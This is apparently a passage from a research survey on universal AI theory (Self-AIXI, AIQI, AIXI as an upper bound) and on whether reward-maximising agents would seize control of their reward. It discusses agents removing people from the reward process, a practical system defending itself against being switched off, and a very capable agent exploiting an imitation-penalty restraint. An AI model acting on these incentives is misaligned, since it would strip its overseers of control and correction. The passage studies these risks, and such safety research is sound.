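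Catt and colleagues concluded that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's. This requires the policies Self-AIXI considers for itself to include the one it actually follows, which depends on its own forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues showed that reflective oracles, or their own inductor, can meet this condition. They also pointed out that Self-AIXI models itself separately from its environment. It can therefore predict its own choices well without recognising that an anvil could destroy the computer that makes them.

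Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agreed with Wyeth's criticism that the proof about Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions. They repaired the proof by having the agent act randomly on a small fraction of its steps. The modified agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best policy.

### AIQI and its guarantees

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also has no model of the environment. For each possible action, it forecasts only the discounted total of the rewards it will receive over a fixed number of steps if it takes that action and then continues as usual. It does not forecast a camera image or a person's reply. It usually takes the action with the highest forecast, and occasionally acts at random.

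The forecasts come from universal induction over rules that predict such totals. The agent learns each total late. If it counts 12 steps of reward, then at step 100 the latest total it knows is for the action at step 88. AIQI therefore records totals in its history only at regular intervals and uses a separate predictor for each position within the interval.

Kim and Lee proved that, with probability one, AIQI's shortfall from the best policy eventually stays within any margin the designers choose. They assumed that AIQI's predictors include the true rule for its future rewards, which reflective oracles can again ensure. AIXI has no such guarantee for margins below 1/4, because it never acts at random and can stop exploring too early. With a margin of 0.1 and rewards that lose 10% of their value per step of delay, the theorem requires AIQI to act at random on at most one step in 1,000.

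That small amount of randomness never ends. If AIQI has two actions available and one would take it over a cliff, it takes that action with a probability of at least 0.0005 per step, however bad its forecast is. After 10,000 steps beside the cliff, it has about a 99% chance of having gone over. The probability would be the same if the action injured a bystander instead.

AIQI can also undervalue a correct action because another controller made mistakes after taking it. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, the agent learns from another controller's history. The task gives a reward of 1 if every step is correct, 0 if the first step is correct but a later one is wrong, and a small reward if the first step is wrong. Suppose the small reward is 0.3, and the other controller finished the task only 15% of the times it started correctly. AIQI learns that a correct first step is worth 0.15, so it prefers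 the wrong one. AIXI would work out that it could complete the task itself.

Kim and Lee gave AIQI the same context-tree method as MC-AIXI-CTW and compared the two on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it did not have to search before each move. However, they had reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's search in the grid to 40 samples per move, and they acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computing time. They also left out a delay between recorded totals that their theorem requires, so the experiments do not test the theorem's guarantee.

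AIQI matters to the argument about reward seizure because it has no explicit planner. Suppose obedience is worth 0.8 and taking control of the reward, which remains possible, is worth 0.95 after allowing for the risk of failure. With a margin of 0.1, AIQI must eventually reach at least 0.85, so it cannot obey forever. The guarantee holds only in the limit and for an ideal predictor, but it shows that removing an agent's planner does not by itself remove the incentive to seize reward.

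### AIXI as an upper bound

In *From AGI to ASI* (first released in June 2026), Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, measured by the Legg-Hutter score. They suggest estimating what superintelligent systems could do by extrapolating up from today's systems and by studying AIXI as the limit. Because AIXI starts without any data, they say it should be compared with a method for training a model, while a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system could do better than AIXI on particular tests, since AIXI has the highest score only on average over all computable environments.

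Algorithms that approximate AIXI from below improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. In AIXItl, for example, each extra bit of program length doubles the computing time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold per year. At that rate, AIXItl's maximum program length could grow by about three bits a year. They note that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly all realistic problems, and that breakthroughs have come from more efficient search.

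Genewein and colleagues also see a possible link between AIXI and the way companies now build AI. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited form of universal prediction. AIXI's equation would then suggest adding planning and decision-making to the predictor. They leave open how far present systems already do this, through the software around the model or through training by reward, and describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

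### From "AIXI cannot be built" to "its dangers are irrelevant"

In 2003, Goertzel doubted that his impressions of AIXI had much bearing on the system he was building. Genewein and colleagues have since given this attitude some support. They say universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell anyone how to build an engine.

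AIXI also isn't a model of how weaker agents behave just because none of them can score higher. An agent with half its score doesn't necessarily want half as much control over its reward. It might play games very well and never consider where its reward comes from.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard noted that the argument about reward seizure does not depend on AIXI being incomputable. It requires an agent that pursues reward, plans well enough to get control of it, and has the opportunity. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle. Chess shows that an unachievable ideal can still be relevant, because no computer can search the game exhaustively, but a program can beat every human without playing perfectly.

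In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues applied this reasoning to policy. They considered any agent that plans over a long horizon much more effectively than people do. If such an agent maximises reward that people may one day withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. They doubted that tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, and proposed that governments ban developers from building these long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

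This proposal can hold even if no one can build AIXI, but it requires that agents far less capable than AIXI could outplan people in the real world. No theorem about AIXI can establish that. A less capable agent might have the incentive but no workable plan.

Practical systems may not share AIXI's limitations either. Even if AIXI would not account for the possibility of its own death, a practical system might have learned from human writing about computers that someone could switch it off. If it also pursued reward over a long horizon, it would have a reason to defend itself that AIXI may lack.

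### From "AIXI would seize its reward" to "trained systems will"

A trained system might not have a long horizon. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. An agent with this discount has little reason to begin a takeover that needs thousands of steps, though it might still interfere with its reward if that took only a few. Developers can choose a short horizon, but they have a reason to lengthen it because they also want systems that can complete long projects.

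The trained system might also not pursue reward. AIXI's equation contains the sum of rewards, and MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI both compare forecasts of reward before they act. Kim and Lee note that some other methods learn a policy directly from experience. Training by reward can produce such a policy without any forecast of reward in it, so Turner's objection might apply to it. The theory of AIXI cannot settle whether Turner or Cohen is right about trained systems, because it does not describe how training gives a system its goal.

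The system may not be good enough at planning either. Genewein and colleagues list robust planning among the clear practical limitations of today's models, along with continual learning and tasks with very long inputs. These limitations offer some protection now, but developers are working to remove them. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking the present approach beyond human level, though they cannot rule one out.

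Training might restrain even a system that meets all three conditions. Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, then train it further by reward, with a penalty for behaviour to which the original imitator assigns low probability. If people rarely seize control of a reward signal, the penalty should discourage the model from doing so.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this restraint could fail for a very capable agent. A Bayesian imitator has no data on how people behave after unprecedented events, so it must assign some probability to strange behaviour. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to a person responding to a new event by repeating one simple action forever. An agent that does this incurs a total penalty of about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. The penalty hardly grows after the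 first few steps, because the imitator then gives a high probability to the behaviour continuing. If the action brings an extra reward of 0.2 per step for 1,000 steps, and a unit of penalty cancels a unit of reward, the agent gains 200 in reward for a penalty of about 14.

They accepted that the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly this failure. They also trained a language model using rewards and found evidence that the problem could plausibly matter in practice. As a remedy, they proposed a more cautious imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, so the agent cannot exploit the imitator's guesses. Like the pessimistic agent with a mentor, this design gives up some reward and needs a person available to answer.
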